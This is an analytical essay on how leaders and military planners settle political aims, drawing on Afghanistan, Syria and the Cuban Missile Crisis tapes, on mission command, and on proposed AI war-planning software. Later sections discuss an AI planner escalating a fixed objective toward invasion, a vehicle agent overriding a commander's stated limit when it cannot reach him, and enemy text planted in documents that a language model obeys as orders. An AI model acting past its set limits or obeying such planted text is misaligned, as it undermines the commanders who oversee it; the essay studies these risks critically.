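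Something close to this happened over Afghanistan in 2009. The military offered President Obama deployments of 20,000, 40,000 and 85,000 troops. The largest was politically impossible, and the uniformed leadership backed 40,000. Obama told the Joint Chiefs, "I have one option that was framed as three options." He authorized 30,000, and when Pentagon officials kept trying to renegotiate the details, he spent a day dictating a precise five-page order, which presidents almost never do. The military got clear guidance, but only after most of a year of argument, much of it about troop numbers.

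The Pentagon began crisis planning for Syria in March 2011, although the White House never formally said that it meant to intervene. The military had designed the process for quick decisions, but it ran for two years without one, and many of the options went out of date as the country fell apart. After twenty-five months, General Dempsey sent the Senate Armed Services Committee a short public letter with five options, each with its own end state, costs and risks. Davidson and her colleagues say that many civilians had been waiting for just such a document. The letter did not solve the crisis, and it disappointed anyone hoping for a quick fix, but it finally showed readers what each aim would require.

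Sometimes military planning never begins. A former official told Davidson and her colleagues that George W. Bush agonized over intervening to stop the killing in Darfur, but his military advisers refused to discuss options without a formal order to plan. The civilians never issued one because they assumed it would leak at once. In the late 1990s, James Steinberg, President Clinton's deputy national security adviser, found that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs "simply did not want to provide options" against transnational terrorism, and the administration handed much of the work to the CIA. Both accounts come from frustrated civilians, and the Darfur source is anonymous, so the generals might tell these stories differently. But a National Defense University team that studied the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan also often found a "broken dialogue" (NDU Press, 2020).

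The term "end state" may itself be part of the difficulty. Davis argues in *The End of End State* that the US military took most of its strategic vocabulary from tactics. A battalion can say when it has taken a hill, but a government trying to manage a civil war in another country may never reach a point that could be called an end state.

### Expecting the aim at the end

Jim Golby, an Army strategist who had advised a vice president and a chairman of the Joint Chiefs, argues in The Strategy Bridge's *Improving Advice and Earning Autonomy* that officers should assume a political end state will come at the end of the decision-making process. They should also assume that leaders will keep revising it afterwards. In the meantime, he writes, officers should plan in parallel for several possible end states and talk to civilian leaders about which problems they might want to solve. He complains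 that countless meetings end with a Joint Staff officer telling civilians they must decide what they want before the military can begin on options.

Golby also wants officers to provide options they think unwise, with an honest account of the risks, and to say when they cannot predict what will happen. He once overheard a general discussing a civilian request to outline a ten percent budget cut. The general said the services could manage it, but he wasn't going to tell the civilians that because then they might do it. In Feaver's terms this is shirking, and a general who doesn't want a war can shirk in the same way by repeatedly asking for clear objectives.

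A planner's reluctance can serve the country when the war is a bad idea and the leader has no answer about its aims. But from outside, that reluctance looks the same as the leader's confusion. Bosnia may also have been a case of the inflated troop estimates that Feaver describes. Estimates from 1992 that intervening there would take 400,000 troops paralysed the Clinton administration when it took office. Golby notes that Clinton came to think Powell's options had inflated the numbers, and that the options changed significantly after Clinton appointed a new chairman of the Joint Chiefs.

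On paper, American doctrine leaves room for much of what Golby wants. Joint Publication 5-0, the manual for joint planning, describes planning as a repeated dialogue between commanders and civilian leaders. It provides for in-progress reviews, at which the defence secretary can change the guidance behind an unfinished plan, and for regular reviews of approved plans. But in the edition that Davidson and her colleagues examined in 2016, the process still began with a directive from the secretary, and civilians were supposed to have settled the big questions about objectives before detailed work on forces and risks began. The commander then offered several courses of action for reaching the end state in the directive. A review of that kind compares ways to reach the same end state, so a leader who has begun to doubt that end state must raise the matter herself.

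Civilians also have to take part. A former national security adviser told Davidson and her colleagues that "nobody shows up for the planning". Central Command alone employed over a hundred planners in 2013, while many civilian agencies have no planning staff.

### A planner that waits and a planner that guesses

An AI planner that won't start without a complete objective would behave like the officer in Golby's meetings. Leaders would have to choose an aim without knowing what it would take to achieve, or get their estimates from somebody else. More likely, an official with a deadline would type in an end state just to get the software to run, and the software would treat that hasty phrase as the government's settled aim.

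A planner that starts with a guess about the political aim gives leaders something to react to, but the guess can also become the aim by accident. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Bush administration implied in speeches that the war was meant to bring democracy, while General Franks explicitly defined the end state as regime change. His definition was clear enough for his staff to plan for, but it left out most of what the president had been promising, and hardly any senior officer challenged the mismatch. Central Command received instructions to plan for stability only in August 2002, and an untrained staff of fewer than a hundred began planning for postwar recovery and civil government in early 2003.

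A planner who has to guess a leader's aim would do better to make several guesses and label them as guesses. In the case of the strait, the planner could sketch an escort and minesweeping operation and a campaign to take the cliffs, and give each a rough duration, cost and chance of drawing in the neighbouring power. The leader might choose one, or discover that she would rather pay the toll. Dempsey's letter set out options in this way for Syria, after two years of staff work. Officers want the end state first largely because detailed planning takes weeks, and they don't have time to do it five times. Software like the tools in the Nellis test, which drafted courses of action in under a minute, could make it much quicker to plan several options in parallel. But drafting is only one step of planning, and generals are reluctant to offer rough options because they can't be sure the forces and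 transport will be available. Quick estimates would help a leader only if they were roughly right, and somebody would have to check them against past operations.

Her time would be as scarce as before, so a planner that can draft fifty end states in an hour would still have to choose two or three to show her. The drafts would also leave a record. Officers told Davidson and her colleagues that one hypothetical option, if it reached the press, could trap the Pentagon into a risky course of action. A file containing a detailed plan to overthrow the coastal state's government might do the same, even if the software had drafted it only to find out whether she wanted it.

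## What does the Cuban Missile Crisis show about working out aims and options together?

On 16 October 1962, McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, told President John F. Kennedy that an American U-2 spy plane had photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. The missiles could carry nuclear warheads more than a thousand miles, far enough to hit Washington. The Soviet government had insisted that it was sending Cuba only defensive weapons, and Kennedy had warned in September that he would act if it sent offensive ones. For thirteen days Kennedy argued with a small group of advisers about what to do, until the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed on 28 October to remove the missiles. Kennedy secretly taped many of the meetings, so historians can follow how his aim changed, sometimes within hours, as his planners told him what each option involved.

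### The first day

The John F. Kennedy Library's *President Kennedy's appointments, October 16, 1962* (1996) gives a transcript of the first meeting. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, said that, broadly, the United States could either strike suddenly or bring in its allies and warn Khrushchev and Fidel Castro, the Cuban leader, so that they had a chance to back down. McNamara, already defence secretary, wanted everyone to accept as premises that any air strike had to come before the missiles were ready to fire, and that it had to hit airfields, aircraft and possible nuclear stores as well. He thought it might kill two or three thousand Cubans. Bundy asked whether he was sure the strike had to be so wide. McNamara said he was, because Cuban planes might otherwise bomb the American coast.

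Kennedy then listed the options: a strike on the missile bases, a wider strike that took in the airfields and anti-aircraft missiles, and both of these plus a blockade. His brother Robert, the attorney general, added invasion. At this stage the blockade was meant to accompany bombing. "We're certainly going to do number one," Kennedy said, meaning the strike on the missiles. He wasn't ready to decide on the others but wanted preparations to begin. Bundy asked whether he had ruled out a political approach, and somebody, probably General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said they would develop both the political and military approaches.

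The John F. Kennedy Library's *Off the Record Meeting on Cuba* (1996) notes that the Chiefs, their commanders and McNamara had agreed that afternoon to expand the attack to all significant military targets in Cuba. Taylor told Kennedy that evening that the Chiefs would rather take no military action than carry out a limited strike, which would give up surprise and leave Cuban aircraft able to hit back. Kennedy answered that a bigger attack made a much broader struggle more likely. "Let's not let the Chiefs knock us out on this one," he said. Nobody had yet planned the small strike he kept returning to, and McNamara promised him a plan for it.

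Bundy asked how much the missiles changed the strategic balance. McNamara reported that the Chiefs thought they changed it substantially, but his own answer was "not at all". Kennedy half agreed, since the Soviet Union could already destroy the United States. He remarked that he should have said in September that he didn't care about missiles in Cuba. But he had said the opposite, and he thought doing nothing would increase the risks. The missiles now mattered to him mainly because of what others would conclude if he accepted them.

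McNamara then asked what kind of world they would live in after the first hundred sorties, and how they would stop at that point. He said nobody had thought through the consequences of any option, and he wanted State and Defense to put them on paper that night. He also sketched a course between diplomacy and bombing, in which American planes would watch Cuba constantly and the navy would stop further offensive weapons from arriving. After Kennedy left, McNamara admitted that this course didn't look very acceptable, "but wait until you work on the others".

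Kennedy couldn't understand why Khrushchev had taken the risk of putting missiles in Cuba. He said it was as if the United States had suddenly put a major number of them in Turkey, which would be "goddam dangerous". Someone, apparently Bundy, replied, "Well, we did, Mr. President." The United States had about fifteen Jupiter missiles in Turkey, and their removal became part of the settlement.

### Was removing Castro an aim?

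Rusk had mentioned on the first morning that they might decide this was the time to "eliminate the Cuban problem". The US government was already trying to bring Castro down through Operation Mongoose, a programme of sabotage and infiltration. Robert Kennedy pressed for more sabotage that afternoon, according to Naftali and Zelikow in *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*. In the evening he wondered aloud about a pretext for war, such as sinking "the Maine again", a reference to the American battleship whose loss in 1898 helped start the war with Spain.

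President Kennedy was less eager to invade Cuba. He told the Chiefs on 19 October that the United States didn't really have to, and that Cuba was one of the difficulties it lived with, like the Soviet Union and China. The next day Robert Kennedy said this was the last chance to destroy both Castro and the missiles, while Rusk said the objective was the missiles and not, for the time being, Castro. This distinction affected the blockade. Stopping oil would have damaged Cuba's whole economy, so the president left it out at first, and the navy let the tanker *Bucharest* through.

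An organization was still working toward the older aim of overthrowing Castro. According to the John F. Kennedy Library's *Summary Record of the Sixth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962), CIA director John McCone reported on 26 October that he had halted an operation to land fifty agents in Cuba by submarine. The Mongoose committee met the same day. A planner that inferred the president's aims from his government's activities would have had good reason to include Castro's overthrow.

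### Berlin and the Joint Chiefs

*The Presidential Recordings* (Naftali and Zelikow, 2001) transcribes the tape of Kennedy's 19 October meeting with the Joint Chiefs. Kennedy began with Berlin, whose western half was an allied enclave inside East Germany. He expected that if he attacked Cuba, Khrushchev would take Berlin, leaving Kennedy no reply except nuclear weapons, "which is a hell of an alternative". If he blockaded Cuba, Khrushchev might blockade Berlin. If he did nothing, he thought the Soviets would put pressure on Berlin anyway once the missiles were ready.

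General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force disagreed. He thought the Soviets wouldn't retaliate if Washington said firmly that it would fight for Berlin, and he called the blockade "almost as bad as the appeasement at Munich". Admiral George Anderson saw only a military solution. General Earle Wheeler of the Army recommended a surprise strike, a blockade and an invasion, because only troops on the ground could make sure no missiles were left. The Marine commandant, David Shoup, asked why the United States should attack these missiles when it had lived for months with a much larger Soviet threat. Kennedy agreed that the missiles added to the danger but didn't create it.

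The Chiefs were mostly answering a narrower question than Kennedy's. They wanted to protect the United States from weapons in Cuba, and their advice was reasonable for that purpose. Taylor admitted that they had never settled their view of the political requirements. Near the end of the meeting, Wheeler pressed Kennedy on whether he agreed with them if he decided on military action, and Kennedy said, "Yeah." After Kennedy had left, with the recorder still running, Wheeler told the others that the president really seemed to want the blockade. He had inferred this from Kennedy's remarks about Berlin, and he was right for the moment.

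Naftali and Zelikow write that Kennedy was less sure of the blockade after meeting the Chiefs, perhaps because of what they had said. Bundy had also changed his mind overnight, and now favoured a surprise strike instead of doing nothing. Kennedy asked him to keep the air strike option open. The meeting with the Chiefs is usually remembered for LeMay's belligerence, though, and in an article on the History News Network, a sceptical Kennedy interrupts him.

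### Choosing the quarantine

At the Chiefs' meeting the next morning, Taylor warned that the president might want to strike as early as the following day, according to the State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 20*. That afternoon Kennedy chose the blockade.

The John F. Kennedy Library's *Minutes of the 505th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1962) show that Kennedy had two written plans in front of him. McNamara presented the blockade, which would keep more missiles out and might eventually remove those already there. But it would be slow, and he thought the United States would have to offer something in return, such as withdrawing its missiles from Turkey and Italy. Bundy, Taylor and the Chiefs supported the other plan, an air strike of 800 sorties. McNamara said it would destroy two-thirds of the missiles at best. Taylor argued that the Soviets would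 soon hide them and that this was the last chance to hit them.

Robert Kennedy proposed a blockade first, then a strike if necessary. The president liked the idea because within a day or two of starting the blockade he would know whether work on the missile sites had stopped. The blockade was partly a way to learn more before deciding whether to strike. The administration called it a "quarantine", as Rusk had suggested.

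Kennedy's aims were still shifting. He refused to discuss giving up the American base at Guantánamo, but he would talk about the missiles in Turkey later, if the Russians raised them. He said he could live with the Soviet bombers in Cuba and ordered strike plans that covered only the missiles and their sites. By the next day he had changed the plans again. The State Department's *Memorandum of conversation among the President, Attorney General, Secretary of Defense* records a decision that any strike must also hit the airfields, and "complete agreement" that military action must include invading and occupying Cuba. On 22 October, hours before announcing the quarantine on television, he remarked that a message from the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, contained the best argument for taking no action. He then asked for strong arguments to explain what he was about to do, according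 to the John F. Kennedy Library's *Minutes of the 507th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1962).

Kennedy's advisers changed their positions about as much as he did. On 17 October, McCone (1962) proposed in *Memorandum for Discussion* to give Castro and Khrushchev a day's notice and then launch a massive surprise strike. Three days later he opposed an immediate strike and wanted a blockade with a 72-hour ultimatum.

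### The last Saturday

The State Department's *October 23, 1962* shows that the advisers, now called the Executive Committee or ExComm, discussed that day what to do if Soviet or Cuban gunners fired on a U-2. They expected American aircraft to destroy the battery responsible. Four days later a Soviet missile brought down a U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Several advisers wanted to carry out the agreed reprisal, but Kennedy held off to see whether the gunners fired on the next day's flights. The reprisal had seemed sensible as a general rule, but on that Saturday it might have started the war he was trying to avoid. Officers in Cuba had fired without Moscow's approval, though Kennedy couldn't have known that.

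Khrushchev had also increased his demands. On Friday he had hinted privately that he would withdraw the missiles if Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba, and on Saturday he publicly demanded that the Jupiters leave Turkey as well. Almost all the advisers opposed a trade, fearing that Turkey and the other NATO allies would feel abandoned. Kennedy kept telling them that most people would think the offer fair and that he would find it hard to justify a war to keep obsolete missiles in Turkey. That evening his brother Robert met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. He offered the promise not to invade and privately assured Dobrynin that the Jupiters would leave Turkey within a few months, provided Moscow kept quiet about it. Most of ExComm didn't know about this assurance. Khrushchev accepted the next morning, and the Jupiters were removed in April 1963.

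Eliot Cohen's unequal dialogue fits the first week well, but the last Saturday less so. That day Kennedy was holding on to his aim against his planners' advice more than he was discovering it with their help. The earlier argument may have prepared him for this, because McNamara had told him a week before that the United States would have to offer something in exchange.

### A planner with only the first day's aim

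Suppose an aide had typed Kennedy's words into planning software at noon on 16 October, and nobody had consulted Kennedy again. Kennedy had said that the United States would certainly take out the missiles, but he had not decided on a wider strike or an invasion. A programmer who wanted a fixed objective might have set the software to maximize the probability that no missile in Cuba survived to be fired.

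A strike on the missile sites alone would score badly, since Taylor had already said it would never be completely effective. Hitting the airfields and anti-aircraft batteries as well would raise the score. So would surprise, which rules out warning Khrushchev or consulting the allies. Occupying the island would raise it most because, as Wheeler argued, nobody could otherwise be sure the missiles were gone. The software would therefore move from the limited strike Kennedy had accepted to the invasion he had declined to decide on. The Chiefs had moved much of the way toward invasion by six o'clock the same evening without any software. If a more careful programmer had limited the targets to the missile sites, the plan would have left some missiles standing and still started a war. In either case, McNamara estimated that the earliest strike would be on Saturday the 20th, the day Kennedy chose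 the blockade.

Nobody in Washington knew what that strike would have faced. McCone told the meeting of 20 October that he couldn't confirm that any nuclear warheads had reached Cuba, but they had been arriving since early that month. Americans learned only in 1992 that the Soviet force also had about a hundred warheads for shorter-range weapons, which it could have used against a landing. McNamara estimated that there were 6,000 to 8,000 Soviet personnel in Cuba, but there were more than 40,000. The invasion plan would have sent between 90,000 and 250,000 Americans against them. Nuclear war might not have followed, because Moscow had forbidden its commander to use the warheads without permission. But Soviet forces attacked Anderson's plane without Moscow's authorization, so they might have disobeyed that order too.

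No question to Kennedy could have uncovered the warheads, since he didn't know about them. A planner that was sure of his aim but properly doubtful about Soviet forces might have been just as cautious, provided its objective accounted for the harm of a nuclear war. So the danger from the warheads doesn't by itself support asking about aims. But the questions did steer Kennedy towards an action he could stop or follow with something stronger, which is very useful to a leader who is badly misinformed.

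The kind of question also mattered. If the software had asked Kennedy at noon whether his aim was to destroy the missiles, he would almost certainly have said yes, and his answer would have confirmed the wrong plan. Bundy's and McNamara's questions helped because they were about what the missiles changed and what would follow a strike. According to the State Department's *October 1962*, Kennedy's speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen, that day wrote two pages of questions that the government should be able to answer before an attack that might lead to nuclear war.

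But the questions took time. On the first morning, McNamara took it as a premise that any strike had to come before the missiles were operational. By 20 October, the intelligence briefing listed sixteen as operational, and Kennedy said that day that they might come to wish they had acted earlier.

### Did Kennedy know what he wanted?

On one reading, Kennedy had his aims from the beginning, and they became clear during the argument. He wanted to avoid a nuclear war, keep Berlin and the alliance, and not look weak, and he wanted the missiles gone if he could do it without sacrificing those aims. "Take out the missiles" was a first guess at how to get all this, and he dropped it as he learned what a strike would involve. On the other reading, he hadn't decided how much missiles in Cuba mattered to him until he had to choose between particular plans, so even a very good planner could not have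 found a complete answer on 16 October. Psychologists and economists have studied preferences that people form as they choose, and this research bears on whether a machine could learn a leader's aims at all.

Kennedy's fear of escalation fits the first reading. He gave it as his reason for resisting the Chiefs on the first evening, repeated it to them on the 19th, and acted on it when he held back the reprisal on the 27th. The second reading better explains his position on the bombers. On 20 October he was content to leave them in Cuba. Two days later his television speech listed them among the offensive weapons, and in November he kept the quarantine going until Khrushchev agreed to remove them. Perhaps he had always wanted them gone and saw that, after Khrushchev's retreat, he could get them removed at little risk. His move from missiles only on the 20th to airfields and invasion on the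 21st is harder to explain by a change in risk, though on the 21st he had also heard an Air Force general go through the strike plans in detail.

We can't tell from the record whether Kennedy was revealing settled aims or still forming them, because nearly every time his stated aim changed, his information had changed too. In either case, a planner on 16 October should not have treated his first statement as final. Over the following week, a planner could have stopped asking once it had learned his aims if they were settled, but if he was still forming them, his answers on the 20th were as provisional as those on the 16th, and one more question might have changed them again.

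### One crisis

Kennedy alone had the final say, which nobody disputed, and he had recently failed at the Bay of Pigs. He had approved the landing of Cuban exiles there in April 1961, with several of the same advisers and much less questioning. On the first evening of the crisis, Taylor joked that the war plan now called for a quarter of a million Americans to take an island that the United States had sent 1,800 Cubans to invade. Comparing the two decisions suggests that questioning helped, but by 1962 Kennedy was also more experienced and more suspicious of his generals.

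Kennedy also had time. He and his advisers kept the discovery secret for six days, about as long as McNamara had thought they could hope to, and during those days they could change their minds without anyone accusing them of weakness. A government that has been at war for years, with casualties to justify and promises to keep, might find it much harder to change its mind.

The tapes are better evidence than historians usually get, but Kennedy controlled the recorder and knew when it was running. Censors have cut some passages, and the tapes don't include the talk with Dobrynin, which took place elsewhere. According to the foreword to the John F. Kennedy Library's *Cuban Missile Crisis Meetings* (1962), written transcripts are "imperfect abstracts" of conversation. Readers first relied on Bundy's transcription for the last Saturday, though he had taken part in the arguments he was transcribing.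 It appeared in *October 27, 1962 ExComm Transcripts* (Bundy and Blight, 1987).

The memoirs are even less reliable. In *Thirteen Days*, published posthumously, Attorney General Robert Kennedy (1969) says he passed a note on the first day comparing the planned air strike to Pearl Harbor. He was making that argument by the 19th, but on the tape of the first evening he looks for a pretext and asks whether they should just get the war over with. The book also obscured the assurance about the Jupiter missiles. Sorensen, who edited it, admitted in 1989 that the diaries it was based on were more explicit. For about twenty years, the public story was that President Kennedy had stood firm and conceded almost nothing. A language model trained on the books of that period would have learned the wrong lesson about what he was willing to trade.

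Kennedy was also lucky. On the day Anderson died, another U-2 strayed over Siberia and Soviet fighters took off to intercept it. Off Cuba, American destroyer crews dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing it carried a nuclear torpedo. The careful discussion in Washington did not influence what the submarine's officers did.

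## How do soldiers act on aims that are not fully spelled out?

The officers of the Soviet submarine off Cuba had to act without asking Moscow what it wanted. Most soldiers at war face a milder version of this problem, acting on orders written before the current situation arose. Western armies deal with it mainly through mission command, in which a commander states the purpose of an operation and leaves subordinates to decide how to achieve it. If an AI war planner could work this way, leaders might not have to spell out everything they want.

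### From Jena to the American manual

After Napoleon beat the Prussian army at Jena in 1806, Prussian reformers spent decades rethinking how to command large armies spread over wide battlefields. According to the U.S. Army manual *Mission Command* (ADP 6-0, 2019), they realized that a commander in the field often understood the battle better than the general staff did, and could respond faster if he had the authority to decide.

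Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, wrote that a general who keeps intervening takes over work that belongs to others and soon has more than he can finish. He also believed that no plan could be relied on beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force, so he wanted commanders to issue only essential orders. Under *Auftragstaktik* (mission tactics), a subordinate received a goal, the resources for it and a time limit, and chose the method himself. He was expected to act on what he saw, even if that meant violating earlier instructions. The German army wrote the idea into its regulations in 1888, and under American regulations of 1905, officers were to stress the object and "leave open the means to be employed".

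The Army now lists seven principles of mission command: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and the acceptance of risk. It has often fallen short of them in practice. While the Army was preparing the 2019 edition of the doctrine, General Stephen Townsend, the head of its training command, admitted that many soldiers found mission command "confusing or insincere", according to the U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command*.

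### Securing a hospital

A commander's intent is supposed to guide subordinates once the plan no longer fits. In Australian doctrine, it covers the purpose of the operation, the method and the end state, according to *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026). American officers often list key tasks instead of a method. In Chief Executive's *I Don’t Know What I’ve Said Until You Tell Me*, Major General Douglas Crissman gives an example from an Iraqi city. His tasks included controlling access to the main roads and securing the hospital. In his end state, residents would see their own police and army guarding the streets with American soldiers visibly in support, and everyone who needed medical care could get it.

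Suppose a captain is told to secure the hospital. He rings the building with wire, puts soldiers on the roof and leaves one gate, where his men search everybody who comes in. Nobody attacks. By evening the wards are nearly empty, because wounded men expect to be arrested at the gate and the new road checkpoints are delaying ambulances. The captain has secured the hospital, but fewer people can get medical care than the day before.

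If he knows only the task, he will think his job is done. If he also knows the end state, he can see that he is failing, and he can move his men back from the doors, ask the Iraqi police to run the gate or wave the ambulances through. The intent allows him to give up some security in these ways. None of these changes would help planning software meet a fixed objective of minimizing attacks on the building, since an empty hospital is probably safer.

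Now suppose the doctors have fled to a clinic in the next company's sector. Guarding the clinic would serve the end state better than guarding the hospital, but the colonel may have had other reasons for holding the building, and soldiers who turn up unannounced in a neighbour's sector can get shot. Disciplined initiative is the duty to pursue the commander's intent, within the limits he has set, when the orders no longer make sense. The captain should call the colonel and the neighbouring captain before he moves, and act alone only if he can't reach them and can't wait.

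### The limits on initiative

Commanders give subordinates more freedom in some operations than in others. The U.S. Army tells them to tighten control when many units must act together in a short time, as in an air assault or a river crossing, and to loosen it in operations such as a pursuit. Commanders also keep some decisions for themselves. They can delegate authority but not responsibility, so a colonel still answers for what a captain does with that authority.

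Too much freedom can be as harmful as too little. In the Sinai campaign of 1956, Moshe Dayan, the Israeli chief of staff, gave his brigades a target and a direction and told them not to signal for more men or weapons. At one point, one brigade looked on while two others fought for an objective. Dayan later recognized that his brigade commanders had failed to coordinate their movements because he had left them so free.

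Before loosening control, the Army also expects commanders to weigh a unit's training, the trust between the unit and its commander, their shared understanding of the situation, and any legal or ethical ambiguity. An officer who applied these factors to an AI planner would keep the planner under tight control for now, at least on politically sensitive matters.

The Army also wants officers to understand the intent of the commander two levels above them. For a captain, that is the brigade commander. The leader who wants the strait open is far above both of them, so the captain may never learn that she fears the neighbouring power. An AI planner in a national headquarters might be only a level or two below her, so if it misunderstood her purpose, the mistake would spread to every unit under that headquarters.

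### Saying it back

A colonel can't tell from "Yes, sir" whether a captain has understood him. In a backbrief, the captain explains in his own words what he has to do, why, and how he plans to do it. *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command*, Freestone's paper for the Australian Army Research Centre, compares this with radio readback, where the receiver repeats the exact words. Readback catches misheard words, but it would not have helped at the hospital, because the captain could repeat "secure the hospital" correctly and still misunderstand it. If he had described his single gate and the searches, the colonel could have objected before anybody unrolled the wire. American officers also give a confirmation brief with their peers listening, so the neighbouring captain would hear the plan too.

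A subordinate's question can also improve a commander's intent. At the Army's training centre in the California desert, a brigade commander proudly wrote a long statement of intent, most of which told each unit what to do. When a battalion commander asked him to clarify the battalion's mission, the brigade commander, somewhat frustrated, told him which job mattered most and said that if he got it wrong, another force would not be able to get through. This answer was arguably a clearer statement of purpose than the written one.

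An American experiment published in 2000 tested how well this works in four active-duty battalions. Each battalion commander wrote an order with a statement of intent, and his four company commanders spent a week writing their own orders from it and briefed them back to him. The researchers then changed the situation. In one version, the enemy had blocked a company from its assigned mission, though the company could still serve the battalion's larger objective. In the other, the company had succeeded easily and had to decide what to do next. Each company commander said what he would do, and the researchers compared his answer with what his battalion commander had expected.

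The battalion commanders judged that the company commanders' answers matched their intent in 17 of 32 cases. In three of those, the company commander had misread the situation and reached the right answer by luck, and in another three the two commanders' decisions differed substantially. That left 11 genuine matches, about a third, even after a week's work and a briefing back. Time together did not seem to help, though company commanders had served under their battalion commanders for anywhere from one week to 21 months. With only sixteen company commanders, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Still, the result is a reason not to compare machines with an idealized staff in which everyone knows the commander's mind.

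The company commanders who did well went back to the written intent when the situation changed, while those who did badly generally didn't. Some who did badly refused to act without more information, and others stuck to their assigned mission even when nearby events threatened the whole battalion.

### What a machine has of this

Software can reread the intent before every decision, so it could easily avoid that mistake. It can also recall the manuals better than any captain. The Army says trust comes partly from a common education and professional language, which let even hastily assembled units work together. A model trained on military texts has much of that education and language.

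Context is harder to supply because, as Freestone points out, people leave most of what they mean out of their sentences and rely on the listener to fill it in from the surroundings, the earlier conversation and a shared culture. In a programming language, each expression has one meaning, and the programmer has to state everything the computer needs. Military language is somewhere between ordinary speech and code, with standard order formats and code words that remove some of the ambiguity. But a commander seldom writes down that he wants to avoid casualties, because everyone in his army knows it, so neither a person nor a machine can get that intent from the order itself. Freestone concludes that models will improve but human language will not, and that armies should limit language models and agents to low-stakes work such as translation and summaries.

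His argument proves less than he thinks. Armies have always used ambiguous language, and the captain with the hospital has to interpret it too. Writing "reopen the strait" in code would also force a programmer to settle the toll and the other questions the leader has left open, and the code would hide that she hadn't decided them. Freestone's warning about deception is stronger. Language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, so an enemy can plant text in a document that the model then treats as an order, whereas a captain who picks up an enemy leaflet doesn't obey it.

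The other gap between soldiers and software is accountability. People trust one another's word partly because liars lose face, feel guilty and get punished. Software can't be court-martialled, so Freestone thinks it can't hold a place in the chain of command as a soldier does. He would want stricter limits on it than on a soldier even if it understood orders equally well.

Hepworth and colleagues are more hopeful. They want armies to talk about human command, in which a machine acts freely within a commander's intent, instead of human control of each machine action. Following an assessment by the security analyst Robert Bunker, they rate machines against the principles of mission command: "yes" for competence and risk acceptance, "no" for mutual trust, and "yes and no", depending on the context, for shared understanding, intent, orders and initiative. The rating for risk acceptance is too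 generous. Software can estimate a risk very well, but accepting one also means answering for it, which remains the commander's responsibility.

The story they invented to illustrate their proposal shows its weakness. A driverless vehicle must carry an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The commander chooses one of three routes and tells the vehicle to put concealment above speed, and to notify him with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5 percent to the travel time. The vehicle confirms the mission, route and limits in a backbrief. Then a fallen tree blocks the track. The detour would add 7 percent, and the vehicle's message to the commander doesn't get through, but it takes the detour anyway. When word reaches the commander, he approves, and Hepworth and colleagues regard this as what one would expect in a team of people.

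The story ends well, but the commander gave the vehicle a number without explaining it. If he chose 5 percent because he wanted to hear about delays, the vehicle did well. If he chose it because friendly artillery was going to shell the other tracks later that afternoon, the vehicle would have driven a wounded man into the shelling. A sergeant who had sat through the morning briefing might have known the commander's reason, but the vehicle had only the number, just as the planner at the strait had only a fifty-mile line on a map.

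Jovana Davidovic, a philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo and the University of Iowa, worries that an AI agent will change a commander's intent while carrying it out. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Davidovic (2026) describes how an agent told to maintain air superiority over a sector breaks this into smaller goals, such as watching the area and identifying threats, and reorders them as things change. The agent also decides when to consult a person. Engineers can write an explicit rule for that, but if a language model runs the agent, the model has to interpret the rule. Because the agent remembers past events, it may also respond differently to two situations that look identical to its human supervisors.

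A captain also breaks goals into smaller ones and decides when to call his colonel, and mission command requires him to. But the colonel can ask him why and hold him to his answer, and a captain makes such choices slowly enough for people to follow. Davidovic is writing mainly about software that sifts sensor data to find targets, which works too fast for anyone to follow. A planner that spends an hour on a draft is easier to supervise. However, she also argues that a person who makes the final choice from material an agent has selected may contribute little to the outcome. This applies to planners too, because a leader who compares three plans sees only plans based on the software's interpretation of her aim. Davidovic suggests keeping some of the controls outside the language model. In the strait, an ordinary program could hold back any plan that came near the neighbour's border until a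 named official approved it.

### A machine that gives a backbrief

A Dutch project, described in *How a machine can understand the command intent* (Schadd, Sternheim and colleagues, 2025), tried to build the backbrief into the software. Before software can score simulated courses of action, somebody has to spend time programming in the commander's aim by hand. The researchers wanted commanders to be able to write their intent freely, as they would for their own officers.

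Schadd and colleagues' tool first analyses the language and grammar of the written intent to pick out the relevant information. It then shows the commander its interpretation, partly as a picture, so that he can check it. Finally, it turns the intent into a measure of effectiveness that a computer can calculate for each simulated course of action. Schadd and colleagues devised a numerical metric for how well the tool interpreted an intent, and they showed the results to platoon commanders of the 11th Airmobile Brigade. The officers were pleasantly surprised by how much the tool captured, and they liked being able to check its interpretation.

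Their reaction is encouraging, but it is only an impression, and their surprise depends on what they expected. It shows that a machine can give an officer something worth correcting, but not that he would want the plan with the highest score, and the researchers call the measure a first step. The order of the steps also matters, because once the commander approves the picture, the software has a fixed objective again. He might be satisfied with a picture of a ring around the hospital, since the problem appears only in the highest-scoring plan, where the wards are empty. He would do better to see the measure together with that plan, because people find it easier to object to a consequence than to a formula.

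### Encoding the intent in advance

Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University think stopping to ask is the wrong approach altogether. In *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026), they propose a model called SYNTHComm, which would build a commander's intent into the software beforehand.

They begin with the usual safeguard, a person who approves or vetoes each strike. They argue that by the time the software requests approval, it has already positioned forces and ranked targets, so the person can choose only from the options that remain. Requiring approval at every earlier step would fix that but would sacrifice the speed that makes the software worth having. They want people to decide in advance, by setting constraints the system may not break and weights for how much each consideration counts. These settings then shape every decision the system makes, including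 thousands that nobody would have had time to review.

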